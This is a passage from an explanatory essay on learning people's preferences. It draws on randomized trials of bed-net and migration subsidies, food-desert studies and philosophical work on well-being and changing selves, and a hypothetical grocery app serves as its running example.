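A year later the effect seemed to reverse, and households with more subsidized neighbours were less likely to buy a net, although this estimate is uncertain. Dupas suggests that the neighbours' nets had reduced malaria in the area, so people had less need for their own. The malaria data are consistent with this but too sparse to confirm it. If Dupas is right, a preference learner that saw only the second year's sales could wrongly infer that people had lost interest in nets, when the nets had in fact worked well enough to reduce the need for more.

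### Separating learning from anchoring

Many development workers worry that people who get something cheaply will come to think of the low price as normal and refuse to pay more, which economists call anchoring. The higher sales in the second year show that anchoring didn't outweigh learning, but a smaller effect could still have been present. To separate the two, Dupas fitted a model in which a household facing a higher price than before buys a net if

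m·γ·v > ε + a·p₂ + λ·r·(p₂ − p₁).

On the left, m is how good the household now thinks the net is, γ is the local malaria risk, and v is the household's need for another net. On the right, ε covers all other influences, p₁ and p₂ are the prices in the two phases, and the coefficient a measures how much each shilling matters. The last term is anchoring. Its strength is r, and λ reflects that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

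Learning changes m, while anchoring depends on p₁. In the model, a household that got its net free and one that paid 50 shillings learn equally much from a year of use. If anchoring matters, the household that got its net free should be less willing to pay 150 shillings. Random differences in how many neighbours had nets help to separate learning and anchoring from the effect of the fall in malaria.

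The estimates imply that experience with the net raised its perceived quality by 41%, which increased demand as much as cutting the price from 150 to 105 shillings. The estimated anchoring effect was small and could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, it implies that getting the first net free reduced later demand about as much as a 16-shilling price increase, so the learning effect was nearly three times as large.

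These figures depend on assumptions that the experiment couldn't check. Dupas assumed that a second net is worth 85% as much as the first, and the learning effect is much smaller if the two are worth the same. The model also treats ε as unrelated from one year to the next. If some households were keener on nets in both years, they would tend to buy both times, which could look like learning in the model's estimates. The basic comparison between randomly assigned prices doesn't have this problem.

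The design may also have made anchoring less likely. Each voucher stated the normal retail price, and people could see that their neighbours had been offered different discounts. A shop that sold the net cheaply for a month without giving this information might get a different result. Dupas also tested whether free nets made people expect other health products to be free, by offering some households a half-price water disinfectant five months later. Those who had been offered a free net were no less likely to buy it.

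### A bus fare to find work

Every autumn in Rangpur, in north-western Bangladesh, work runs out before the rice harvest while food prices rise, and many families miss meals. Cities a bus ride away have jobs. In 2008 Bryan and colleagues selected 1,900 poor households in 100 villages and randomly divided the villages into four groups. One group got a cash grant of $8.50 per household, enough for a return trip, on condition that someone travelled for work. Another got the same amount as an interest-free loan. Households in both groups could get another $3 if the migrant checked in at the destination. A third got only information about jobs and wages, and the fourth got nothing.

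Information had no effect. In both the group that got information and the group that got nothing, 36% of households sent someone to work elsewhere that season. The share was 59% with the grant and 57% with the loan, so the money led about 22% of households to send a migrant who otherwise wouldn't have gone. As in the example above, a loan worked nearly as well as a gift. Families would have expected some leniency if the trip failed, and only 80% of borrowers repaid.

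Bryan and colleagues estimate that families who sent someone on a trip because of the money consumed 30% to 35% more on average, including 550 to 700 extra calories per person per day.

After the researchers stopped paying, migration remained 8 to 10 percentage points higher in the villages that had received money, both one and three years later. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Incentives for Seasonal Migration and Food Security in Bangladesh* gives the simple rates as 47% in those villages and 38% in the others after one year, and 39% and 32% after three.

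Assuming the money affected later migration only through the first trip, a little under half of the households it persuaded to migrate went again the next year. The others may have stopped because their first trip went less well. In the villages that had received money, people who went again had done better on their first trip than people who stopped. There was no such difference in the other villages, where most migrants had travelled before. This pattern would be expected if people learn from a first trip whether migration suits them.

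But many migrants gained a connection to an employer as well as knowledge. Of the people in the paid villages who were still migrating in 2011, 60% went back to an employer they had worked for before. A rickshaw owner in Dhaka has to trust workers with a valuable vehicle, and one who has already returned it safely is less of a risk than a stranger. The trial made migrating itself a better option for these people, so they might have kept doing it even if they had known from the start how much they would like city work.

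It also helps to explain why the benefits didn't spread between neighbours as they did with bed nets. A household was no more likely to migrate in 2009 if more of its friends had migrated the year before. People can learn from a neighbour that a net is comfortable, but they can't easily benefit from a neighbour's good reputation with an employer.

### Why they hadn't gone before

If the trips were so profitable, it is odd that some people went only when offered a bus fare. Bryan and colleagues first explained this by saying that people feared going hungry if a trip failed, and several results support this explanation. Households closest to subsistence were the least likely to migrate without help and responded most strongly to the money. In a later experiment, a loan conditional on migrating increased migration more than an unconditional loan, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of cash.

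The researchers also offered a loan whose repayment terms depended on rainfall in the town of Bogra, since heavy rain there means less work. This insurance is most useful to people who would work in Bogra. Among households that the researchers had randomly assigned to go there in 2008, the offer raised migration by 31.5 percentage points, compared with 9.7 points among other households.

Yet Bryan and colleagues admit that their model can't account for the size of the main effect. An ordinary level of risk aversion (σ of about 1.5) reproduces it for a single season, but only if the calculation ignores households' earlier chances to save up and migrate. People who understand that they can repeat a successful trip every year should already have saved up for one, or gone after a good harvest. The average household in the study had 745 taka in cash savings, and the grant was 600. In the model,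 nearly everyone would soon have tried migrating, so few people would be left for an incentive to affect. For enough people to remain after four years, σ has to be about 11. After ten years, even a σ of 20, which the researchers consider implausible, isn't enough.

They considered other explanations for the gap. A strong dislike of being away from home would explain why people stayed, but it would also have made the small payment less effective. Undue pessimism, which seemed to hold back commuters and players of the fruit game, doesn't fit well either, because new migrants were no more likely than regular ones to say that the trip had gone better than expected. People may find it hard to save a lump sum, or may give too little weight to the future, but the data aren't enough to tell. The lasting increase in migration is well supported, but without knowing what had held people back, it is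 hard to predict where else a subsidy would have the same effect.

### What happened at scale

When the experiment was repeated in 2014 with 5,764 households, the offer raised migration even more, by about 25 percentage points when few households in a village got it and by about 40 when most did. The charity Evidence Action then expanded the programme, called No Lean Season, to more than 140,000 eligible households a year. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) compared villages with and without loan offers in the original districts. The offers raised migration by 4 points in 2017, which could have been chance, and by 12 points in 2018. They had no effect in 2018 in neighbouring districts that were new to the programme.

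Mitchell and colleagues blame much of the drop on the loan officers' incentives. The lender judged officers by the number of loans they made, and someone who already plans to travel is more likely to accept a loan than someone who has never gone. Officers who follow this incentive will lend mostly to people who would have travelled anyway.

After the 2018 season, only a little over half of eligible households remembered being offered a loan, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers made nearly twice as much effort to reach regular migrants as to reach people who needed the loan to go. But the estimate relies on memory, and someone already planning a trip has more reason to remember a travel loan. The researchers found no sign that migrants were crowding each other out of jobs, and changes in the population since the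 earlier experiments didn't explain the drop.

The lender's own records showed no problem, because about 41% of eligible households migrated with a loan in 2018, the same share as in 2008. The difference appeared only in the comparison with villages that got no offers. A grocery app that offers spinach vouchers could have the same problem. If success is measured by how many households redeem the vouchers, the app will learn to send them to people who already buy spinach. Most of the vouchers will be used, but the app will collect almost no data on households that have never tried spinach.

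Evidence Action ended the programme in 2019. In *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, it cites the 2017 results and the loss of its local partner, which it had dropped over bribery allegations that an investigation could not corroborate. It stresses that migration subsidies may still work. The charity evaluator GiveWell counts two trials of such subsidies with strong positive results and two in which migration didn't rise significantly.

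Evidence Action also reports, separately from the decision to close the programme, that a truck fell on a shelter at a brick kiln in January 2019 and killed 13 sleeping workers. Five were from households in the programme, and four of those five were boys aged 15 to 17, whom the programme's rules excluded. Evidence Action found no evidence that the programme had increased migration by minors. But the accident shows that a failed trial can do far more harm than the loss of a bus fare.

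A larger subsidy isn't necessarily better. Bryan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Encouragement and distortionary effects of conditional cash transfers*, studied payments for seasonal migration in rural Indonesia. When the payment exceeded the cost of travel, it drew in people who had little to gain from the work itself, and migrants' earnings fell. Many of these people would presumably stop migrating when the payments ended, but that would be weak evidence of what people held back only by the cost of travel would choose.

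### Deworming pills and cookstoves

The same learning that raised demand for bed nets can lower demand for other products. Kenyan schools gave out free deworming drugs, which can leave a child nauseated for a few days. Kremer and Miguel found in *The Illusion of Sustainability* that people were less likely to take the drugs if their friends and relatives had been exposed to the programme. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, researchers measured this exposure by asking respondents whom they talked to most often about children's health and whether those people had links to schools that had received treatment early.

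The effect was especially large among families with more schooling. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by The Communication Initiative, says that these families began with particularly favourable beliefs about the drugs and quickly revised them downwards. This makes it less likely that people refused out of ignorance. Treating neighbours makes worms less common, which could reduce demand, as a similar effect may have done with bed nets, but Dupas reports that Kremer and Miguel attribute most of the effect to learning.

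Much of the benefit of deworming goes to other people, because treated children spread fewer worms. A family can therefore be right that the pills aren't worth it for them, even if the village is better off when everyone takes them. Kremer and Miguel found that health lessons didn't change behaviour, and they consider it unrealistic to expect people to pay for the drugs voluntarily.

When the programme introduced a small fee, take-up fell from 75% to 19%. This drop isn't clear evidence that families had anchored on a price of zero. Dupas points out that the study had no comparison group of families who faced the fee without having had free pills first. Such families might have been more willing to pay because they wouldn't yet have known about the side effects.

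People took longer to become disappointed with improved cookstoves, which give off less smoke than traditional ones in laboratory tests. In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) followed households in India for four years after a large randomized trial of one such stove. People inhaled less smoke at first, but this benefit was gone by the second year, and their health didn't improve. Households used the stoves irregularly and less over time, and they neglected repairs. In an earlier version of the paper, Hanna and colleagues concluded that households placed a low value on the stoves, judging from how they treated them.

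Dupas had predicted that one-time subsidies for stoves would raise later demand, because people tend to overestimate how hard it is to adapt their cooking. The Indian trial makes this prediction look doubtful for the stove model it used, though it didn't test the prediction directly, since it didn't measure whether people would buy another stove. It is weaker evidence about stoves in general, because a family that gives up on a stove that needs frequent repairs might still want a more reliable one.

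The Indian households had the chance to use the stoves for years before abandoning them. In a Bangladeshi experiment described in *Prices, peers, and perceptions (P3)*, only 5% of households bought a modern stove at full price. Most of the others had presumably never cooked on one, so their refusal shows only what they expected of it.

### When a refusal is informed

In the water filter example, a trial raised demand because the families had expected too little benefit to buy the filter at full price. If they had expected too much, they would have bought it without a discount, and three-quarters of them would have been disappointed. A trial therefore tends to create lasting demand for a product that people underrate, as with the Olyset, and to reduce demand for one they overrate, as with deworming.

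A subsidized trial must last long enough for people to notice the benefits as well as the drawbacks. Water disinfectant makes water taste of chlorine from the first glass, but a family may need many months to notice that the children have diarrhoea less often. A bottle lasts about a month, so families who give up after the first one have learned about the taste but very little about the benefit. In a study that Dupas cites, giving Kenyan mothers one free bottle had no effect on whether their households used disinfectant two years later, while repeated free trials did seem to increase long-run use.

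Even after a long trial, it is unclear why a household doesn't buy the product. To find out, a researcher could compare households that had the trial with similar ones that didn't, first when the product is full price and then when it is free.

| What households do after the trial | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Buy at full price more often than households that had no trial | Lasting demand |
| Don't buy, but take the product free and use it | The price is too high for them, or more than they think the product is worth |
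| Don't use the product even when it is free, after a long trial | Informed rejection, at least of this version |
| Don't use the product even when it is free, after a short trial | They may have noticed only the drawbacks |

The last three rows look the same in a purchase record. After the household's month of cheap vegetables, the grocery app could occasionally add a free bag of spinach to an order and ask whether anyone ate it. If the bag keeps going to waste, the app can reasonably stop recommending spinach. If the family eats it every time but never buys any, the app should check the price before inferring anything about their taste.

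## Supermarkets in food deserts

A food desert is a low-income area without a supermarket or large grocery store, where the only nearby shop might sell tins and frozen pizza. Many people assume that diets in such areas are poor because local shops sell little healthy food. If so, a new supermarket should improve them. *Moving Beyond “Food Deserts”* describes two ways this could work. The store could serve people who already want healthy food but can't easily get it, or it could create demand among people who have rarely come across it.

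Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption in *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, using the grocery purchases of up to 61,000 US households a year from 2004 to 2016. They scored each household's groceries with a version of the government's Healthy Eating Index, which adds points for foods like vegetables and whole grains and subtracts points for ingredients like salt and added sugar. The richest quarter of households scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the poorest quarter.

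Weighted by population, 55% of zip codes with a median income below $25,000 have no supermarket, compared with 24% of all zip codes. But shops stock what local people buy, so poor supply could result from poor diets as well as cause them. The researchers used three methods to separate these two effects.

### When a supermarket opens

During the study, 6,721 supermarkets opened in the United States. Allcott and colleagues compared each household's purchases before and after a store opened within a ten-minute drive. Chains don't choose locations at random, but they are unlikely to open a store just when the people nearby change their tastes.

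| Households | Share of spending going to the new store's chain | Share of spending going to all supermarkets | Healthfulness of groceries (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1.5 points | No clear change | +0.004 |
| Poorest quarter | +2.0 points | No clear change | +0.005 |
| In food deserts | +1.9 points | −0.3 points | +0.007 |

None of the changes in healthfulness was statistically significant. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval for food deserts, about 0.023, is only 4% of the gap in healthfulness between rich and poor households. On average, poor households also have only slightly fewer supermarkets nearby than rich ones, so the researchers conclude that local access to supermarkets explains at most 1.5% of the gap.

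The new stores took most of their customers from other supermarkets. Households in zip codes without a supermarket already bought about 85% of their groceries at supermarkets, travelling nearly seven miles on average to shop. For most of them, the new store shortened the trip but added little to what they could already buy.

The average could hide larger gains for the few households that had been cut off from supermarkets, such as those without a car. Most households in the data recorded only packaged food with a barcode, so the study would largely miss a switch to loose vegetables.

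### Studies of particular stores

*New Neighborhood Grocery Store Increased Awareness Of Food Access* (Cummins, Flint and Matthews, 2014) compared a Philadelphia neighbourhood that got a new supermarket with a similar one that didn't. At least six months after the opening, residents rated their access to food more highly, but their fruit and vegetable intake had not risen relative to the other neighbourhood. About half had shopped at the new store, and 27% used it as their main one. Everyone already lived within 1.5 miles of a full-service food shop. The follow-up included only 656 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

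The results in Pittsburgh were more positive but harder to explain. Dubowitz, Ghosh-Dastidar and colleagues (2015), in *A New Supermarket in a Food Desert*, report that some parts of residents' diets improved after a store opened in the Hill District in October 2013. According to *Changes in Diet after Introduction of a Full Service Supermarket* (2015), residents ate 222 fewer calories and nearly three fewer teaspoons of added sugar a day than before, and a comparison neighbourhood did not see these improvements. But regular customers of the store didn't improve significantly more than other residents, and fruit and vegetable intake fell in both neighbourhoods. Since 99% of people already shopped at supermarkets at least occasionally, it isn't clear that the food sold at the new store caused the change.

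RAND's *Opening Supermarket in Food Desert Changes Diet and Neighborhood Perceptions* (2015) notes that the Philadelphia study and a New York study, both of which found little effect on diets, had relatively small samples and limited data on what people ate.

Later research in New York found a small effect on children's weight. NYU Langone Health's *New, Improved Supermarkets Trim Childhood Obesity in New York City* describes a study of eight new or renovated subsidized stores. Within a year, the obesity rate among students living within half a mile fell from 24.3% to 23.3%, while the rate among students farther away stayed at 23.3%. The review *Food Environment and Childhood Overweight/Obesity* gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2 percentage points. Another review, *The impact of the consumer and neighbourhood food environment on dietary intake*, includes a study of 293,124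 schoolchildren whose body mass index (weight relative to height) fell when supermarkets opened nearby and rose when they closed.

These results may differ from the national one because children can't drive to another shop. In New York, obesity risk fell more among younger students than among teenagers, who have more freedom to travel. *Examining the effectiveness of place-based interventions to improve public health* also describes a study in which body mass index fell after a grocery store opened in a neighbourhood with no other food store within walking distance, though the reviewers considered that study at high risk of bias. A new store may help most where it adds options. But the New York researchers had no data on what the students ate, so they can't say whether healthier food was the reason obesity risk fell.

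### When a household moves

A household that moves gets new neighbours, with their own eating habits, as well as new shops. Allcott and colleagues observed 20,031 moves between zip codes and 11,728 between counties. In the few years after a move to another county, the healthfulness of a household's groceries shifted by about 11% of the difference between the two counties. This probably overestimates the effect of the move, because people who move to healthier places may also be getting richer or changing their lives in other ways.

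Allcott and colleagues calculate that location explains at most about 3% of the gap between rich and poor households in how healthy their groceries are. The figure is low partly because people who move are slow to change what they buy, and partly because the average healthiness of groceries differs by only 0.08 standard deviations between the counties where rich and poor households live. Even if movers fully matched the average of their new county, location would explain only about 14% of the gap, or 20% if the calculation used zip codes.

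### A model of what people would buy

To estimate what poor households would buy if they had the same shops as rich ones, Allcott and colleagues built a model of demand. Leaving out differences between places and years, the calories that a household buys from a product group, such as vegetables, are

exp(δ) / (p − v − ξ),

where p is the price per calorie, v is what the household would pay for the nutrients in each calorie, ξ is the value of qualities the data don't measure, and δ is the household's general demand for that group.

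Suppose vegetables cost $5 per 1,000 calories. One household values the vegetables' nutrients and other qualities at $1 and another at $3, so the effective prices are $4 and $2. If δ is the same for both, the second household buys twice as much.

To compare purchases at different prices, the researchers needed price differences unrelated to local tastes, because shops may charge more for foods that local people especially like. They used the fact that supermarket chains differ in which foods they can supply cheaply. If one chain can supply apples cheaply and another pizza, apples will be cheaper in towns where the first chain has more stores. The researchers measured each chain's price advantages using its stores in other counties, then weighted them by the chain's local presence.

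This works only if chains don't offer the lowest prices on the products their own customers like more than other shoppers do. Nobody can test that directly, but the predicted prices were unrelated to the tastes expected from local demographics, and the estimates barely changed when the researchers allowed tastes to differ between regions.

In simulations, giving the poorest quarter of households the same prices as the richest made almost no difference to the nutritional gap between them. Giving them the same products as well closed only about 10% of the gap, and Allcott and colleagues attribute the other 90% to demand. The simulated households could switch between 45 product groups but not between products within a group, such as from white bread to wholemeal.

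The model also predicts that a subsidy for healthy food, limited to the poorest quarter, could close the whole gap for $11 billion a year. That is about $350 per household, and about 15% of the budget of SNAP, the main US food aid programme. Equal prices would do nothing to the gap because rich and poor households already face similar prices, whereas the subsidy would make healthy food cheaper for poor households than for rich ones. Allcott and colleagues call the estimate suggestive and recommend testing such subsidies in randomized experiments.

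### What the model counts as demand

In this model, demand means every reason people would buy different food if offered the same products at the same prices. Education accounts for about 20% of the link between income and demand for healthy food, and knowledge of nutrition for another 14%, though these are only correlations. Habit also counts as demand, because the model is fitted to what people buy now, whatever led them to buy it.

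Roughly half of the apparent preference for healthier nutrients was related to how long foods keep and how easy they are to prepare. The poorest quarter would pay $0.43 per 1,000 calories to have the healthiest mix of nutrients instead of the least healthy, while the richest quarter would pay $1.14. When the researchers accounted for shelf life and convenience, these figures fell to $0.20 and $0.63.

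Demand here includes the effect of poverty itself. A household will pay β/λ for nutrients, where β is how much it values them and λ is how much it values an extra dollar. If a poor household values an extra dollar 2.65 times as much as a rich one, it will pay $0.43 where the rich one pays $1.14, even if both want healthy food equally.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the richest quarter would pay a little to avoid sugar, while the poorest would pay a tiny amount to get it. A difference in the value of money can change how much people would pay, but not whether they want more sugar or less.

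The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that poor households are content with their diets. *Household barriers and facilitators to healthy eating* reports a survey in which low-income Americans were more likely than the general population to say that cost kept them from choosing healthy food, but no more likely to say that taste did.

### Whether tastes really differ

Rich and poor people may want different things from food. The American Marketing Association's *Why Low-Income Consumers Avoid Healthy Foods and How to Change Their Minds* (2025) reports that everyone values taste, but poorer consumers care much more about whether food is filling. They also tend to expect healthy food to be less filling and less tasty. The researchers trace these expectations to limited exposure and few chances to experiment with cooking. If they are right, some of the apparent dislike of healthy food comes from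 guesses about food that people have hardly tried.

Parents may also agree about what is healthy but face different pressures. In *A Taste of Inequality*, Fielding-Singh (2017) argues that feeding children has an emotional value for parents beyond nutrition. She told Today that richer and poorer mothers had the same beliefs about healthy food. Richer mothers found it easier to refuse their children junk food because they could say yes to so much else, such as family holidays. For a poor parent, a bag of crisps may be one of the few treats they can afford. The parent does prefer to buy the crisps, but might not if they had more money.

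### Whether tastes change slowly

People may also keep tastes they formed in other circumstances. In *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, Atkin (2016) found that people who had moved between Indian states got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbours did. They kept buying foods popular where they came from, even when these were relatively expensive. MIT News reports that this reduced calories by 5.3% even in impoverished households. Because these families had a pressing reason to change what they bought, this is strong evidence that food tastes can outlast the conditions that produced them.

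Tastes for brands can last even longer. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied Americans who had moved between states with different leading brands. About 60% of the gap between the old state's purchases and the new state's closed immediately, but the rest closed slowly. An earlier version of the paper reports that where people lived 50 years ago still affects what they buy.

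Households adjust faster for some products than for others. When Allcott and colleagues applied their method to Coke and Pepsi, they found that moving to a county where Coke's share was 10 points higher raised a household's own Coke share by only 1.6 points.

A few years of data can't rule out a large effect over a lifetime. Suppose a household closes 10% of the gap between its diet and its new county's at once, and then 3% of the remaining gap each year. It will have closed 18% of the original gap after three years, which is consistent with the data on movers, and 64% after thirty. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Hut that found similarly small effects soon after a move but a stronger link with local eating habits in the long run. In Pittsburgh, the researchers interviewed people only 7 to 14 months after the store opened, and Dubowitz said in WESA's *Former Food Desert, Access Doesn't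 Always Inspire Better Nutrition* that nobody should expect diets to change overnight.

The studies of migrants show that tastes last, but not that deprivation formed the tastes of poor Americans, because migrants keep eating what was popular at home whether or not they were poor there. To test whether deprivation shapes tastes, researchers would need to follow people who grew up poor and became richer, and compare them with people who have the same income now but grew up with more money.

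### When trying a food is too expensive

Many households may have had access to vegetables without trying them often enough to learn whether they like them. Harvard Gazette's *When picky eating is too great a luxury* (2016) describes the sociologist Caitlin Daniel's interviews with 73 parents in the Boston area and her shopping trips with 38 people. Children may need to try a food 8 to 15 times before they accept it. Poorer parents told Daniel that they couldn't afford food their children wouldn't eat, so they bought what the children already liked, which was often high in calories and low in nutrients. Richer parents worried less about waste and were more willing to keep offering a food their child had refused.

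Suppose a serving of spinach and a serving of macaroni cheese each cost 50 cents, and a child refuses spinach ten times before accepting it. The parent spends $5 on wasted spinach and another $5 on macaroni cheese to replace it. Daniel points out that the usual estimates of what a healthy diet costs leave out this waste.

In the model by Delaney and colleagues, one nibble is enough to learn whether a person likes a food, but a child who will come to like spinach dislikes it at first. Repeated tries also change the child's preference, rather than only revealing it. *Helping lower income parents reduce the risk of food waste* (2016), a response to Daniel's research, adds that bitter or sour foods, including many vegetables, are the ones that need several introductions.

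Parents were willing to buy a food once someone else had taken the risk that their child would reject it. Some children had tried Asian pears or pomegranates at school, or asparagus at a friend's house, and their parents then bought these foods because they knew the children would eat them. Parents who liked a wide range of healthy foods also worried less about waste, because they could eat whatever the child left. But many of the poorer parents had limited tastes themselves and would have had to throw the food away.

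Both money and parents' beliefs about taste can limit which foods children try. *‘They Are Kids, Let Them Eat’* reports interviews with parents in a deprived part of the UK. The parents thought that children's tastes were inborn and wouldn't change, so most served what their children already liked. A parent who believes this has no reason to offer spinach again after a child rejects it, even if it is free.

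Daniel's interviews identify a plausible obstacle, but they can't show how much of the national gap it explains. Only 28% of the Pittsburgh households had children, so children's refusals can't be the main reason vegetable intake didn't rise there. Daniel notes that adults may also need several tries, but she has less evidence about them.

The explanations could all be partly true, and a trial could help separate them. Researchers could give some families free vegetables for several months, along with a replacement meal whenever a child refused them, and give other families the same value in cash. If the families given vegetables went on to buy them afterwards and the others didn't, the risk of waste had probably been holding them back. If the cash worked equally well, the main problem was money. If neither worked, the families' tastes might differ or need longer to change.

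### Adding an option and seeing no change

Suppose a supermarket opens near the household and the grocery app adds the store's vegetables to its catalogue, but a year later the household is still buying soup. A preference learner might treat this as a year of refusing vegetables and lower its estimate of how much the household likes spinach.

It should first check whether the new store changed the household's options. The loyalty card covers only one shop, and the household may already have been driving to a supermarket. Daniel found that poorer shoppers often passed nearer stores to make a monthly trip to a cheaper one. If the household already bought spinach on those trips, it may never buy any through the app, even if it likes spinach a lot. If the household could already get spinach but never bought any, the new store is a weak test of how it responds to wider options.

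If the options did change, the learner needs data on whether anyone tried the spinach, and how often. The household may have had access to spinach without trying it, like the Beijing students with uncensored internet. Even a few refusals may reveal very little. Suppose the app assumes that a child who would come to like spinach refuses it one time in five, and that a child who never would refuses it four times in five. Three refusals then shift the app's odds by a factor of 64 toward the child never liking spinach. But if both children would refuse the first eight servings, those three refusals aren't evidence either way, and the odds shouldn't have moved.

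If the app tests demand with free spinach, it should therefore send very small portions with several orders, so that a refusal wastes almost nothing. It should also ask who ate them, because a household's purchases combine the tastes of several people. One woman Daniel interviewed loved collard greens and cooked them often, but the teenage boys she adopted wouldn't eat them, and she eventually cooked only what the boys would accept. An app with only her purchase records would infer that she no longer liked collard greens.

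## Whether to serve preferences held before or after exposure

Even with perfect data on who ate what, the app would have another problem if the household's tastes depend on what the app sends. Suppose the household rates soup 6 out of 10 and spinach 3. A month of spinach would change these ratings, and so would another month of soup.

| | Soup | Spinach |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 3 |
| After a month of spinach | 4 | 7 |
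| After another month of soup | 7 | 2 |

Whichever food the app sends, the household will be glad of it a month later and rate it a 7. The app therefore can't use the later ratings to decide which food to send.

At least part of the shift in the household's ratings must be preference change, because the rating for soup changes too, and the household has little left to discover about soup after years of eating it. If the household were only discovering its tastes, the 3 for spinach would be a bad guess, and the app could trust the later ratings.

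A well-known test for nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options, has the same weakness. A nudge passes the test if the people nudged consider themselves better off afterwards. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) separates people who already have clear preferences, or who struggle with self-control, from people who would be content with the results of more than one nudge. The household is in the last group. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no single answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way.

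### Judges who know both options

John Stuart Mill's answer was to ask people who have experienced both options. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for their well-being. After a month of spinach, the household knows both foods, whereas a household that has eaten only soup is guessing about spinach. Mill's test therefore seems to favour spinach, by 7 to 4.

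Full-information theories extend this idea to whole lives. They hold that what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew what each option would be like. In some versions, including one associated with the philosopher Peter Railton, the fully informed self advises the actual one. These theories handle simple cases well. Sobel imagines someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. The theories count pineapple as good for this person, and it would be odd to conclude otherwise.

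The philosopher David Enoch objects that these theories have no good reason to correct people's desires. Changing a watch's battery makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, if desires are what make things good for people, it's unclear why informed desires should count for more than actual ones. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. He compares this to a careful test of ice cream flavours, in which the tester cleans the person's palate between samples and varies the order.

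That reply justifies trusting what the household learns about spinach, but not every change in its tastes during the month. Suppose the household eats spinach for a month, then soup for a month, and ends up rating soup 7 and spinach 2. It now knows both foods and prefers soup. Mill's test would then favour whichever food the household ate last. Varying the order of the ice creams is meant to detect this kind of distortion.

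### Whether anyone can compare two lives

Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes her doubts about ideal advisers, including that a person may not care what their adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it. A household that rates spinach 3 might feel the same way about advice from its spinach-loving future self.

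Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. A person has to be sensitive to other people to appreciate a life of close attention to them, but insensitive to appreciate a life of cheerful obliviousness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

In an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel raised a related problem about how the adviser would learn what the lives are like. If the adviser lived one life after another, the earlier lives would affect how the later ones felt. If they forgot each life before starting the next, they would end up with verdicts from different points of view and no obvious way to combine them.

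Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that an ideal adviser is impossible, and points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require full information. They might not refute a theory based on what a person would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. Such a theory seems adequate for preferences about soup and spinach, since a person can learn what both taste like without becoming a different person. It may not be adequate for choosing a religion or deciding whether to have children.

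The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like these transformative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, they teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have known otherwise, and also change their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably teaches people what it tastes like without changing their core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Paul's similar example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. On her view, people can't learn from a description what durian tastes like or how much they will value the taste.

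Critics reply that people can often make a good guess about what a new experience will be like. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes can predict roughly what a yellow one will be like, and someone who has raised a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Paul answers that if the earlier experience was similar enough, becoming a parent wouldn't be transformative for that person.

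A preference learner can also use evidence of how other people felt after trying the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss that this evidence has limits. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one can't conclude that they have a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. The app has the same problem if most households come to like spinach but households with small children rarely do.

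Even data from perfectly matched households wouldn't solve the main problem, which is whether the app should send spinach or soup. If every similar household that ate spinach for a month rated it 7, the app could predict the effect of sending spinach very accurately. But similar households that stayed on soup would rate soup 7, so the ratings wouldn't favor either one.

### The case for the preferences people have now

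The case for pre-exposure preferences is that people should have a say in what they become. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines someone who prefers not to have children but would bond with an adopted child and come to prefer being a parent. If the government nudged this person into adopting, they would be glad afterwards, but only because the nudge had changed their values. It doesn't seem legitimate to override someone's wishes on the grounds that they will soon change.

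Later gladness can also be a poor guide when nobody else interferes. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and be glad she had that child and not another, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

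But present preferences aren't always a good guide to a future that will, in effect, be lived by someone else. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

Present preferences may also include a wish to change. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness and dislikes frivolity, but wishes he disliked it a little less. He expects that time with a more light-hearted friend would change him. If the household rates spinach 3 but wishes it liked vegetables, that wish is a good reason for an app that serves current preferences to send some.

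The case for serving existing preferences is weakest when deprivation shaped them. If the household rates soup 6 and spinach 3 because its shop never sold fresh vegetables, an app that defers to those ratings bases the household's meals on what the shop used to stock. *Constructive Alignment* notes that feminist scholars have long refused to take preferences about work, care and obedience at face value where unequal power shaped them. Leaving people alone isn't neutral either, because another month of soup also changes the household's tastes and makes it less likely to choose spinach later.

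### Weighing past, present and future selves

A compromise is to count the preferences of more than one self. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that what someone should do doesn't depend on how they would have felt about a life had they never led it. For the household, this excludes the soup eater's 2 for spinach and the spinach eater's 4 for soup, so only each eater's rating of their own food counts, and these tie at 7.

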